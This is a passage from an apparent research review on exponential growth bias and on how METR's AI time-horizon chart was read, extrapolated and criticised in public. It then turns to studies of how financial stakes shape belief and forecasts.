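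| Task | Linear axis | Logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Read off the number of new cases on one day | 86% correct | 42% correct |
| Say in which of two periods cases rose more | 95% correct | 42% correct |
| Say how the gap between two countries changed | 93% correct | 54% correct |
| Say which country's path a third country would follow | 60% correct | 96% correct |
| Predict new cases on day 10 (correct answer 640) | Too low on average | Too high on average |

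On the linear axis, the average prediction for day 10 was 282 among language students and 414 among computer scientists. Both groups overshot on the logarithmic axis.

The reading errors help explain the overshooting. In the first question, the point lay halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000 on a logarithmic axis. The correct reading was about 300, but many students answered 500, as they would on an ordinary axis. The same mistake on a chart of AI time horizons would inflate a forecast even if the reader drew the line perfectly. The 35-hour horizon in the example lies 55% of the way from 10 hours to 100 on a logarithmic axis. Someone who assumed the space between those marks was evenly divided would read it as about 59 hours.

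It is unclear how often people overshoot on logarithmic charts outside such experiments. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues used smooth curves, and they note that Ciccione and colleagues also found overestimates when the data had no noise, but METR's points are noisy. Hutzler and colleagues found that estimates on logarithmic axes were near or below the target, and Ryan and Evers (2021) report that people generally predicted too little growth in both conditions of their pandemic experiment. The safer conclusion is that a logarithmic axis removes much of the underestimate and sometimes replaces it with an overestimate.

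### Expecting a trend to flatten

In most of these experiments, people who forecast values below the curve are wrong only because the researchers decided that the formula would continue. Fansher and colleagues suggest that experience may explain trend damping, the habit of forecasting too little growth for rising series and too little decline for falling ones. Many real exponential trends turn out to be the start of a sigmoid, so a forecaster who always predicts less growth than a rising trend implies might often do well.

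This defence does not explain all of the evidence, because people also underestimate growth when nothing suggests that it will slow down. In an experiment from Nathan Meikle's dissertation on AI, described below, a hypothetical bank promised a fixed interest rate for 40 years, and most participants still badly underestimated how much the money would grow. The bias therefore seems to involve a failure to grasp compounding, perhaps with some sensible caution as well when the data describe an epidemic or a technology.

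People also expect a learner's improvement to slow down. In *Thinking about doing* (Zhang, McDougle and Leonard, 2022), 50 people each played an online game 50 times, tossing lollipops at a target. Their errors shrank quickly at first and then levelled off, as usually happens when people practise a skill. Another 50 people, who had never played, predicted where a beginner's tosses would land, and the errors they predicted levelled off too. Zhang and colleagues could fit a curve that levels off to 49 people's predictions, and for 37 of them it fit better than a straight line.

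They were less accurate about the details. They expected beginners to start about half as far from the centre of the target as real players did, to learn more slowly, and to finish about a third as far from the centre as real players did. They foresaw the plateau but overestimated the level of skill at which it would occur. If people think of AI as a learner, they might expect its progress to level off for the same reason, but overestimate how good it will be by then. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, and the comparison is loose because a chart of AI progress shows a succession of different models rather than one model practising.

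### Meikle's six studies of AI

The most direct evidence about AI comes from *Unaware or Unaccepting* (Meikle, 2018), a doctoral dissertation in business administration at the University of Utah. Meikle expected people to underestimate AI because of exponential growth bias and to reject its unwelcome consequences because of motivated reasoning. The participants were Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and earned between 10 and 30 cents each.

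In the first study, 213 people estimated when computers or robots would be able to do 12 tasks, or had already done them. Meikle counted four of the tasks as already achieved by the time of the survey in September 2017. The median participant put all four in the future:

| Task | Year achieved, according to Meikle | Median answer | Answered "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat a human at matching images | 2015 | 2020 | 10% |
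| Identify types of cancer in patients | 2016 | 2030 | 15% |
| Beat a professional at poker | 2017 | 2020 | 7% |
| Scan legal documents for errors | 2017 | 2020 | 5% |

AI had arguably already achieved the next four tasks, such as writing news articles or computer programs as well as people do. The median answers for these ranged from 2025 to 2030. The results show that many people had not kept up with AI news. They don't show whether misjudging exponential growth was the reason, because nobody in the study saw a performance curve or had to extend one.

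Meikle tested compound growth separately, with 455 people. Each imagined putting $1 in a bank at one of six yearly rates of return and guessed the balance after 20 and 40 years, without a calculator. Meikle scored each guess by how many dollars it was from the correct balance. These scores rise with the growth rate even if people are always wrong by the same percentage, so they exaggerate how much worse people get. Dividing the median error by the correct balance gives a fairer comparison. For 20 years, the results are:

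| Yearly growth | Correct balance | Median error as a share of the correct balance | Guessed too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.73 | 55% | 61% |
| 25% | $86.74 | 76% | 80% |
| 50% | $3,325 | 99% | 98% |
| 100% | about $1 million | 98% | 92% |
| 250% | about $76 billion | almost 100% | 99% |
| 500% | about $3.7 quadrillion | almost 100% | 99% |

People's guesses became less accurate as growth sped up. At 100% a year, a typical guess was about 2% of the correct balance, which left almost no room for a larger underestimate. METR's original trend was faster, with growth of about 230% a year.

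Three more studies tested whether people accept the results of fast growth. In one, 802 people chose how intelligent computers were compared with humans and how quickly computers were becoming more intelligent. The survey then projected their answers 50 years ahead. For example, someone who said humans were 1,000 times more intelligent than computers, and that computers improved by 50% a year, was told that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Participants then rated their agreement with the projection from 1 to 7. Others did the same exercise with chimpanzees in place of humans.

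Average agreement with the projections was 4.29 for humans and 4.54 for chimpanzees. Among the 318 people who had chosen growth of 50% a year or more, it was 4.31 and 4.89. Meikle interpreted the gap as resistance to the idea of computers overtaking humans in particular. The effect is small, and both overall averages are slightly above the midpoint of the scale, so people did not reject the projections outright. The two groups also chose their own starting points. Someone who thinks computers are already smarter than chimpanzees isn't being asked to accept that computers will overtake them, which might explain some of the gap without any motivated reasoning.

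In another study, 639 people rated their agreement with four predictions about technology, in a neutral, pleasant or unpleasant version. The neutral version of one prediction said that computers and robots would be capable of most human tasks by 2060. The pleasant version added that this would free people to pursue their passions, and the unpleasant one that it would create mass unemployment. Bad consequences made people less willing to believe in progress, lowering average agreement from 4.16 for the neutral versions to 3.66. Good consequences did not raise it (4.15).

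The last study combined the two biases. Meikle told 909 people that computers and robots would either help with or take over a growing number of jobs, at a slow, moderate or fast rate. Participants then rated how much they agreed with a prediction that this would extend to essentially all jobs by the year 4516 (slow), 2101 (moderate) or 2055 (fast). Agreement averaged 4.09 when the predicted result was prosperity and 3.48 when it was poverty. It was also higher for slow growth (3.99) than for fast growth (3.63), though people may simply find a prediction about the year 4516 easier to accept. Meikle had expected fast growth to make people resist predictions of bad consequences even more, but found no significant evidence of this.

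The remaining study went against Meikle's expectations. In 2017, its 388 lay participants answered questions that other researchers had put to AI experts between 2009 and 2013. Asked by what year there would be an even chance of AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, lay people gave a median answer of 2040 and the experts 2045. For a computer passing an hour-long Turing test, in which it has to be taken for a human in a typed conversation, the lay median was 2030 and the experts' was 2040. For a 90% chance, lay people named dates 20 to 25 years earlier than the experts did.

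Meikle did not have the experts' individual answers, so could not test whether the differences were statistically significant. Some of the experts had also answered eight years earlier and might have changed their minds. Even so, the results give no sign that lay people expected human-level AI later than experts did.

In a small pilot survey, Meikle did find lay people expecting slower progress. The median forecast among 100 participants was that self-driving cars would cover 90% of the miles driven in the United States by 2055. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, had told Meikle that this probably wouldn't happen until 2025 or 2030, and called his view more pessimistic than most experts'. In 2026, humans still drive the great majority of those miles, so the lay forecast looks better for now, and its distance from expert opinion doesn't show that lay people underestimated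 progress.

Most of this work was published only in the dissertation. *Unaware and Unaccepting* (Meikle and Bonner, 2024) is a six-page paper in the journal Technology, Mind, and Behavior. A University of Kansas announcement, *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds*, mentions two experiments, so the paper can include at most two of the six dissertation studies. One of its findings, that people reject unwelcome implications even of growth rates they predicted themselves, matches the study with humans and chimpanzees. The announcement also quotes a question about imagining AI that equals human intelligence 20 years from now. None of the dissertation studies included that question, so the paper probably contains some newer work.

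The announcement quotes Meikle as saying that a penny doubled 64 times comes to more than $184 billion. The correct figure is about $184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

### Do lay people extrapolate too far?

Little evidence supports the claim that lay people extend exponential curves too far on linear axes. If an untrained person extended METR's trend from a linear chart, the most likely mistake would be a forecast far below the trend. On a logarithmic chart, the same person would probably extend it quite well, because exponential growth appears as a straight line. This fits the extrapolation explanation, under which changing the axes should change people's beliefs. But it also means that people who make high forecasts from logarithmic charts may just be reading them correctly.

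Critics worry mainly that people don't ask what has kept the line rising. Most of these experiments can't test this, because the researchers score forecasts against the formula. Someone who sensibly expects a slowdown therefore scores worse than someone who assumes the formula will hold forever. A better test would be to tell participants that the growth depends on spending that has to rise tenfold every few years, and see whether they lower their forecasts.

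Hutzler and colleagues came closest, because growth in the epidemics they showed participants was gradually slowing. Anyone who simply extended the earlier growth rate would have guessed too high. Participants generally guessed too low, or about right when the graph had a logarithmic axis. This is some evidence against the idea that people just extend whatever trend they see, although the slowdown was gentle and the graphs already showed part of it.

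Meikle's comparison with experts raises another problem for the extrapolation explanation. People from the same online pool whose guesses about compound growth were 2% of the right answer also expected human-level AI slightly sooner than experts did. If they had chosen their dates by extending a curve, those dates should have been much too late. Perhaps they relied instead on news, films or what other people say. If so, helping the public read charts better might do little to change its expectations of AI.

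It is unclear how far these findings apply to investors or executives. The studies mostly used students, volunteers and people doing small tasks for pay, who answered within minutes and usually without calculating anything. Some barely engaged with the question. In their first study, Fansher and colleagues excluded 400 of 1,198 people for impossible forecasts, such as a fall in the running total of COVID-19 cases. An investor deciding whether to fund a data centre has a spreadsheet, advisers and weeks to think. The investor also has money at stake, which could make the judgment more careful or more biased.

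Averages from the general public are also weak evidence about small, self-selected groups. Even if 90% of people underestimate exponential growth, the other 10% might be the ones who start AI companies or buy their shares. A survey of ordinary people would miss this selection effect.

Technical training on its own may not protect people either. In the Vilnius experiment, computer science students were more confident than language students but no more accurate at first. They learned faster, however, and after two slides of explanation the share who could read a value from the logarithmic axis rose from 35% to 89%, while among language students it rose from 50% to 58%.

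## How one AI chart was read in public, 2025 to 2026

METR published its time-horizon chart on 19 March 2025. Within a year, journalists, investors and executives were using it to predict what AI would do to work and the economy. Unlike the participants in the experiments, these readers rarely had to work out the compounding, because they usually saw the trend line already drawn on a logarithmic axis with a doubling time stated beside it. Most of their mistakes were about what the hours on the vertical axis mean.

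### How the chart spread

METR was the first to extrapolate from its chart. Its announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), predicted that in under five years AI agents would independently complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. Nathan Witkin's critique in the newsletter Transformer, *Against the METR graph*, quotes a version of this prediction from METR's website that says "in under a decade". The announcement explained the 50% success rate and mentioned limitations, but it also predicted that "generalist autonomous agents" would do week-long tasks, which goes well beyond the software tasks METR had mostly tested.

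*The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), by the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, describes how the chart spread. METR's post was widely shared on Twitter, OpenAI's new models scored above the trend in April, and the chart appeared in the Financial Times. People on social media were soon predicting that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest cognitive tasks that take longer than an hour. Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued more carefully that AI had not yet automated much knowledge work because valuable jobs consist of long, ill-defined projects, and that the chart suggested this was about to change.

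In January 2026 the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital extended METR's seven-month doubling much further in *2026: This is AGI*. It concluded that by 2028 agents would reliably complete tasks that take an expert a full day, by 2034 tasks that take a year, and by 2037 tasks that take a century. The arithmetic is roughly right, since a century of working days is about 15 doublings longer than one day, and 15 doublings take less than nine years. But METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours. In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa asked what a three-year horizon would mean. It could mean that AI replaces a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who works entirely alone. METR's tasks involve no back-and-forth with a human, so results on them can't show which meaning is right.

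By April 2026 the New York Times was describing the chart as an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors. Its report, reprinted in The Star as *How do you measure an AI boom?*, says chief executives radically changed their strategies because AI might eventually replace whole departments. It adds that saying the chart is holding up the global stock market may be only a slight exaggeration. The report gives no evidence for that, and companies were already spending heavily on data centres before the chart existed. It also names no politician who relied on the chart, although METR says it wants to inform policymakers.

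METR has a smaller financial stake in the result than most of the chart's users. According to the same report, private philanthropies provide most of METR's funding, and AI companies give it free computing credits but no cash.

Sceptics also picked the METR result that suited them. In a randomised trial published in 2025, software developers using AI tools believed they were about 20% faster but were 19% slower. Sceptics cited this as proof that the coding boom was hype. In a follow-up in early 2026, METR estimated that the tools now probably sped developers up by about 20%.

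### Four misreadings

In February 2026 MIT Technology Review published Grace Huckins's article *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI*. METR's own staff agreed that people were reading too much into the graph. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, argued that a measure that becomes a meme "gains in popularity what it forfeits in precision". Four misreadings are common, and they do not all bias expectations in the same direction.

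A 12-hour horizon refers to the time a skilled person would need for a task, but many readers take it as the time an AI system can work on its own. The New York Times report describes METR's measure as an attempt to track how long agents can work before getting stuck. According to METR, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete, so readers who make this mistake underestimate the agents' speed. They may also expect too much of an agent that has been running for a long time. An agent could spend days solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems, but METR would count that as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

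Describing a 50% success rate as reliability makes readers expect too much. The New York Times reported that the length of task agents could complete "reliably" was doubling, and Sequoia used the same word. In March 2025, the best model METR tested could do some tasks that take experts hours, but was reliable only on tasks of up to a few minutes. Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only if the success rate is at least 98%.

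Nobody knows the time horizon at success rates as high as 99%. Kwa estimates that measuring it at 99% would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, with almost no faulty ones. METR expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the 50% and 80% trends because those two are so similar. Their similarity is weaker support than it seems because, as Kwa points out, both figures come from the same two-parameter curve and so are not fully independent.

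Readers can also overcorrect for the chart's 50% success threshold. An AI that succeeds half the time is very useful when a person can easily check the results, and people fail at long tasks too. The post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares AI with the success rates of METR's human participants instead of a fixed 50%, and suggests that AI would match them in about 2026 or 2027. METR gives those rates little weight because its participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks.

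The first myth on Thompson's list, that the chart measures AI's ability to take over all human jobs, leads readers to expect far too much. METR's software tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score. The people METR timed were also new to each problem, so eight hours of their work is closer to a new freelancer's day than to an experienced employee's. Kwa adds that doubling the time horizon does not double the amount of work AI can take over. An AI system that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix.

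Time horizons can be much shorter outside software. Kwa estimated that Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

AI is also improving outside software, and people who assume otherwise will expect too little of it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the original study to other fields and found similar exponential trends, though the time horizons themselves differed widely. Models' judgment remains weaker but is improving too. According to Newsroom America, METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing new evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

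**A wide range was read as a single number.** METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the original doubling time, that range spans about two years of progress. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy Lee (2026) quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours.

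The true value could be above or below the estimate, so a reader who treats the estimate as exact may expect too much or too little. Treating it as exact also makes small differences look meaningful. AI companies compete for the highest score, but Kwa says it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Lee warned that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be a statistical artefact. Later figures suggest that it was real, although nobody could have known that from the Opus 4.6 data point.

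Some readers handled the uncertainty better. In January, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) did not take the estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, but decided that the January forecast was much too conservative.

### The critics and the replies

Marcus and Davis praised METR's technical paper and most of the care that went into its tasks. Their main objection was to the vertical axis. They argued that someone could build one set of counting and question-answering tasks that take people 30 seconds on average, and another set that take 20 minutes, and GPT-4 might score 50% on both. GPT-4's horizon of four minutes would then depend on which tasks METR chose.

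This is a good argument against treating a horizon as a general measure of intelligence. The critics also concluded that the graph cannot support meaningful predictions, but that does not follow, because a measure can depend on its tasks and still rise predictably on tasks of that kind. They also complained about a lack of peer review, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) later appeared in the main track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

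When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, many people on social media panicked. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, an essay from the same month, Marcus, a psychologist, compared them to someone who sees a baby double its weight in four months and expects it to keep doubling until college, a mistake he calls the "trillion pound baby fallacy". But people know when babies stop growing because they have watched so many grow up, and there is no such record for AI.

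Marcus's stronger point was that much of the recent improvement may have come from tools such as code interpreters rather than larger models, and the chart cannot separate the two effects.

Witkin made a broader criticism, noting that no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of METR's original tasks. METR recruited people to do the tasks mainly through its employees' professional networks. It paid them by the hour, which rewarded slow work, but also offered bonuses for speed. On problems from METR's own code, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the people it hired. If the measured human times are too long, the AI time horizons calculated from them are too long as well.

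Many readers replied that a uniform error leaves the slope unchanged. METR calculated that even a tenfold error would shift the date when AI reaches any given horizon by only about two years. Witkin answered that the errors are probably uneven, because an expert may save far more time on a long task than on a short one.

If experts were no faster on the two-second tasks at the bottom of the chart but 18 times faster on 12-hour tasks, with the gap growing steadily in between, the data would span about 10 doublings instead of 14. The average doubling time would be about 40% longer, but progress would still be exponential. ErnestScribbler's robustness check could not rule out a related problem, that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks.

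Witkin concluded that it is hard to say what of substance we learn from the benchmark. The evidence supports a narrower criticism, that the benchmark's hours are an unreliable guide to what an experienced employee could hand over to AI. One reader of the Transformer article asked critics to write down how far they expected the trend to generalise, so that later results could test their predictions. Such predictions would have been more useful than a general warning against extrapolation.

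### Three popular arguments from trends

Most people do not read METR's methods and are more likely to see a performance curve in an essay about the future. Three such essays were especially prominent between 2024 and 2026. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* in September 2025. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI startup, posted *Something Big Is Happening* in February 2026.

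| Author | Curve | Inference | Stake | Known audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Computing power, adjusted for better algorithms | AI could plausibly do an AI researcher's job by 2027 | Runs an investment fund focused on AI | Technology and policy circles; Ivanka Trump, a former White House adviser, recommended it |
| Schrittwieser | METR's chart and GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations | AI would work alone for a full day by mid-2026 and match experts in many industries by the end of that year | Works for Anthropic | Readers of a personal blog and of posts sharing it; no reliable total |
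| Shumer | METR's chart, along with experience of using new models | AI would work independently for days within a year, for weeks within two, and on month-long projects within three | Runs an AI company and invests in others | Tens of millions of views on X |

In an essay published before METR's chart, Aschenbrenner estimated that growth in computing power and better algorithms each multiplied effective computing power by about three a year, or about ten together. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, then argued that a similar increase in effective computing power would bring another jump of that size by 2027. His conclusion depends on these school-age comparisons, which, unlike the growth rates, did not come from measurements.

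Aschenbrenner asked what keeps the curve rising, and argued that spending on chips and power could not keep multiplying at this rate much beyond the 2020s. On this view, human-level AI would probably arrive within the decade or become less likely in any given year afterwards. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Aschenbrenner's fund managed more than $1.5 billion. The fund gives Aschenbrenner a strong financial interest in others believing the argument now, but most of the money arrived after the essay, so it can hardly explain why Aschenbrenner first believed it.

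Schrittwieser compared people who dismissed AI in 2025 to those who ignored the early growth of COVID-19. The forecast that AI would be able to work for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026 followed closely from METR's data. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, so reaching eight hours would take 1.8 doublings. That is about 13 months at the long-run pace and seven at the faster pace seen since 2024, and mid-2026 falls between the two. GDPval helped answer the objection that METR mostly tests software tasks. But it was a new test with results for only a few models, so the case that AI would match experts across industries rested on a much shorter record than METR's.

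Shumer's arithmetic was also sound. If METR's figure of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 doubles every seven months, it reaches about 16 hours after one year, 54 after two and 177, or roughly a working month, after three. The errors were in how Shumer described the measurement. Shumer called METR's tasks real-world tasks, left out both the 50% success rate and the error range, and treated the time humans take to do a task as the time AI could "work independently". All four misreadings appear in one short passage, and someone who had passed every test of exponential growth could still have made them.

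All three authors had something to gain from belief in rapid AI progress. They also had more direct experience of AI than most of their readers, including, for Aschenbrenner and Schrittwieser, research at leading companies. Readers who came to believe in scaling may therefore have absorbed the views of people with a financial interest or learned from people who saw the evidence first, and the essays fit both explanations equally well.

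### Counting readers and counting converts

Nobody knows how many people these essays or METR's chart persuaded. X counts a view when a post appears on a user's screen, even if the person reads only the first line or thinks it is nonsense. Journalists mostly quote people who reacted strongly, so a fund manager who looked at the chart and changed nothing is unlikely to appear in a story. According to the New York Times report, some people study the chart to confirm what they already believed.

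Marcus and Davis saw the chart's popularity as a sign that people repeat what they want to believe. That may be true of many, but people would also share a chart they considered good evidence. One of their readers reported from an AI conference that investors were more prone to hype than the people building products. This fits the financial explanation, but builders also know more about how the products fail, which could also explain the difference.

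Even when someone did change their mind, it is hard to say why. Shumer's essay came out within days of the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which people could try for themselves. The essay also warned about jobs, compared the present with the start of the pandemic and told Shumer's own story, any of which might have persuaded readers more than METR's numbers did. An executive who cites the chart when cutting a department might have made the same cuts without it. Researchers could separate some of these influences by randomly assigning readers to versions of the essay with or without the METR passage, or with Shumer's financial interests stated at the top, and asking about their expectations before and after.

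## Studies of how money shapes belief and persuasion

Aschenbrenner, Schrittwieser and Shumer all stood to gain if readers believed in rapid AI progress, but a financial interest can work in quite different ways. Money can spread a scaling argument by at least five routes:

- Speakers say what raises funds, whether or not they believe it.
- Speakers come to believe what pays them.
- Companies hire believers, and investors fund them.
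- Audiences with money at stake want the argument to be true.
- Investment buys computing power, which keeps the performance curve rising, so the belief partly makes itself true.

Most of the good evidence comes from outside AI, from experiments with students and from the records of stock analysts, bankers and telecom companies.

### Saying what raises money

In the late 1990s, telecom executives, journalists and US officials often repeated that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T checked the claim in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998) and estimated that traffic was doubling about once a year. The faster rate had been roughly right for a short time in 1995 and 1996. Odlyzko later traced much of the claim's persistence to WorldCom, which owned one of the largest internet networks and benefited when people expected high demand.

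Doubling every 100 days means growing by a factor of about 12.5 in a year and about 25,000 in four years, whereas doubling once a year gives a factor of 16 over the same four years. Telecom companies laid far more fibre than their customers needed, and many of the companies went bankrupt.

The telecom growth claim survived because few outsiders had the traffic data. AI performance curves are harder to invent, since METR tests the models itself and takes no cash from the companies that make them. The telecom claim is more like claims that only the AI companies can check, such as those about the abilities of unreleased models or expected revenue. The telecom case also shows the risk of relying on a short record, because people kept quoting the growth rate for years after it had stopped being true. But it is weak evidence of deliberate deception, since most people who repeated the figure had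 no reason to doubt it.

The evidence that people in AI say what helps them raise money is mostly anecdotal. In *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, a polemical article from late 2025, the economist Servaas Storm argues that AI companies promise the public that AI will benefit all humanity while promising investors a way to replace paid workers. Storm also describes two start-ups that each raised $2 billion in 2025 without a product: Safe Superintelligence, valued at $32 billion, and Thinking Machines Lab, valued at $12 billion, whose founder reportedly declined to tell investors what it would build.

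These deals suggest that investors will pay a lot for well-known researchers. They are poor evidence that investors provided the money because of the scaling argument, especially because Ilya Sutskever, the founder of Safe Superintelligence, has since called for a return to "the age of research".

### Coming to believe what pays

Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein describe a series of experiments on self-serving judgment in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997). Pairs of participants read the same file on a real traffic accident, with one randomly assigned to the injured plaintiff's side and the other to the defendant's. Before negotiating a settlement, each privately predicted what a judge would award and could earn a bonus for being close. Plaintiffs predicted about $14,500 more than defendants did. When participants knew their side before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to settle,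 compared with 6% when they learned it only afterwards.

The timing suggests that much of the bias arises while people read the evidence. If so, an engineer who studied the scaling laws before owning any shares may judge those laws fairly well but be more biased about results that came out later.

Mayraz (2013) objects in *Wishful Thinking* that participants in such experiments have to argue their side, so they may simply pay more attention to the arguments they will need. This objection is a good reason to want a cleaner test of wishful thinking, but it matters less when applying the results to AI executives, who also have to argue their side.

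Mayraz's own experiment involved no arguing. The participants were 145 Oxford students, none of whom studied economics, finance or business. Each saw 12 charts of what were described as wheat prices, actually rescaled share prices, and predicted the price at a later date. In half the sessions the students were "farmers", who earned more if the final price was high, and in the other half they were "bakers", who earned more if it was low. Everyone also earned a bonus for accuracy. An investor reading an AI performance curve is in a similar position, because they have to predict beyond the data and would make more money from some outcomes than others.

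Farmers predicted an average price of £10,118 and bakers £9,728. The £390 gap is about 4% of the average price and is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0016). Mayraz chose at random which sessions were for farmers, so a selection effect can't explain it. Cautious students also had a reason to err in the opposite direction, since a farmer who predicted a low price would at least collect the accuracy bonus if the price turned out to be low.

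Mayraz explains the result with a simple model:

p_r(ω) ∝ p(ω)·e^(ψ·r(ω))

Here p(ω) is the probability that a person with nothing at stake would give to an outcome ω, r(ω) is what the person gains if it happens, and ψ measures how prone they are to wishful thinking. If ψ is zero, the stake makes no difference. If the unbiased forecast is a bell curve with variance σ², and the person gains an amount a for each unit by which the outcome rises, the whole curve shifts by

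ψ·a·σ²

The bias therefore grows with the stake and with the uncertainty. Doubling the standard deviation of the forecast quadruples the bias. The gap between farmers and bakers was £579 on the six charts that students were least sure about and £200 on the other six.

In AI, too, a financial interest probably distorts forecasts more when the outcome is less certain. A company that has already trained smaller versions of a model can forecast the next one's prediction error (its "loss") quite closely, which leaves little room for wishful thinking. The date of human-level AI is far more uncertain, so a financial interest should distort forecasts of it much more.

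The formula does not include the accuracy bonus, and raising the bonus did not reduce the bias. The gap was £206 when the largest possible bonus was £1, £461 when it was £2 and £662 when it was £5. Without four students whose predictions were far from everyone else's, the gaps were £382, £320 and £575. Mayraz could reject a rival model in which people deceive themselves because it feels good, but do so less when mistakes cost more. Students who thought that market prices can be predicted were, if anything, more biased than those who did not.

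The size of the effect is much less certain outside the laboratory. Students could earn at most £12 from the price of wheat. Halving that stake reduced the gap from £420 to £254, as the formula predicts, but only 26 students had the smaller stake, too few to rule out that halving it made no difference. The formula also can't hold for very large stakes, because a founder with a million times as much to gain would then have a million times the bias, which makes no sense for a forecast.

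*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) found a similar bias in five experiments with 1,714 people. Participants had to identify patterns, some of which could lead to an electric shock or a loss of money. They were less likely to identify those patterns correctly, especially when the patterns were ambiguous. The bias disappeared when participants stood to gain money instead, which is hard to reconcile with Mayraz's finding about farmers and bakers. If fear of loss matters more than hope of gain, people who have already put money or years of work into scaling might be more biased than those who only hope to profit from it.

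### What mortgage bankers did with their own money

After the US housing crash, many people assumed that the bankers who had packaged mortgages into securities had known the market was about to collapse. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested this by examining how the bankers bought and sold their own homes. They chose 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference and used public records to follow their property deals from 2000 to 2010. They compared these managers with 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property.

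A manager who expected a crash might have kept the family home, but would at least have avoided buying a second one or moving somewhere more expensive. In 2005, the mortgage managers who owned homes made 12.1 such purchases per 100 people, compared with 7.0 for the analysts and 8.2 for the lawyers. After adjusting for age and existing second homes, only the gap with the analysts was statistically significant. The managers were also no quicker to sell before the crash, and their property investments did worse overall than those of either comparison group.

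The managers' behaviour fits sincere belief better than cynicism. Bonuses could instead explain their purchases, because their average income at purchase rose from about $246,000 before the boom to $339,000 during it. But the analysts had large bonuses too, and the managers' purchases were at least as large relative to income as other people's. Cheng and colleagues could not see whether the managers protected themselves in other ways, such as by betting against housing shares. The researchers also could not tell whether pay had distorted the managers' beliefs or the bubble was simply hard to recognise.

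Checking whether AI staff keep their shares would be a weaker version of the same test. Cheng and colleagues studied homes rather than company shares partly because loyalty affects what employees do with shares. Also, employees of private companies can often sell only at set times. Decisions further from work might reveal more, such as whether staff still save for retirement as though the economy will look much the same in 30 years. If staff privately have high expectations, that would count against the idea that insiders only say what raises funds, but it would not show where the expectations came from.

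### Biases of AI developers

*Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Roy-Stang and Davies, 2025) reviews 20 biases that could affect AI developers, policymakers and the public. Several might strengthen belief in scaling. Someone who has noticed an exponential trend may overlook signs of a plateau, because people tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already think. Developers may avoid bad news about their own projects and overestimate their control over AI systems. Earlier research found that people overestimate their control more in stressful and competitive conditions.

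The paper has no new data on developers, so these are hypotheses. Roy-Stang and Davies suggest experiments to test many of them. Other biases on the list would have the opposite effect. For example, people who expect life to go on as normal will underestimate how much AI changes it. A list like this can't show whether developers expect too much progress or too little.

Roy-Stang and Davies discuss money only briefly in their review. They recommend keeping people with conflicts of interest out of some decisions, but they mention payment mostly as a way to reduce bias. In one experiment they cite, small rewards cut the share of people who made a basic error about probability from 58% to 33%.

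This seems to contradict Mayraz, who found that students stayed biased however much they could earn for accuracy. Experiments by Engelmann and colleagues may explain the difference. Higher rewards for accuracy reduced wishful thinking only when extra effort made the evidence less ambiguous. Thinking harder can help someone solve a probability puzzle but can't tell them next year's wheat price. Paying AI staff for accurate forecasts might therefore improve their predictions about the next training run but do little for those about 2035.

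### Hiring and funding believers

Money could affect whose opinions get heard even if it never changed anyone's mind. In *Analyzing the Analysts* (2003), Harrison Hong and Jeffrey Kubik compared the earnings forecasts of about 12,000 stock analysts with their job moves between 1983 and 2000. Accurate forecasters were more likely to move up to a prestigious brokerage, but among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than their peers also had better careers. Accuracy mattered less and optimism mattered more when analysts covered companies whose shares their employer had helped to sell, and also during the stock-market boom of the late 1990s.

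A career system like this fills senior jobs with optimists and also encourages ambitious analysts to sound optimistic. Researchers can't separate the two effects using job records alone.

Suppose half of 1,000 equally informed researchers believe AI scaling will continue and half doubt it, and AI companies hire 100 of the believers and 10 of the doubters. About 91% of company researchers would then believe scaling will continue, even though nobody had changed their mind. An outsider who met only company researchers would greatly overestimate the agreement in the field.

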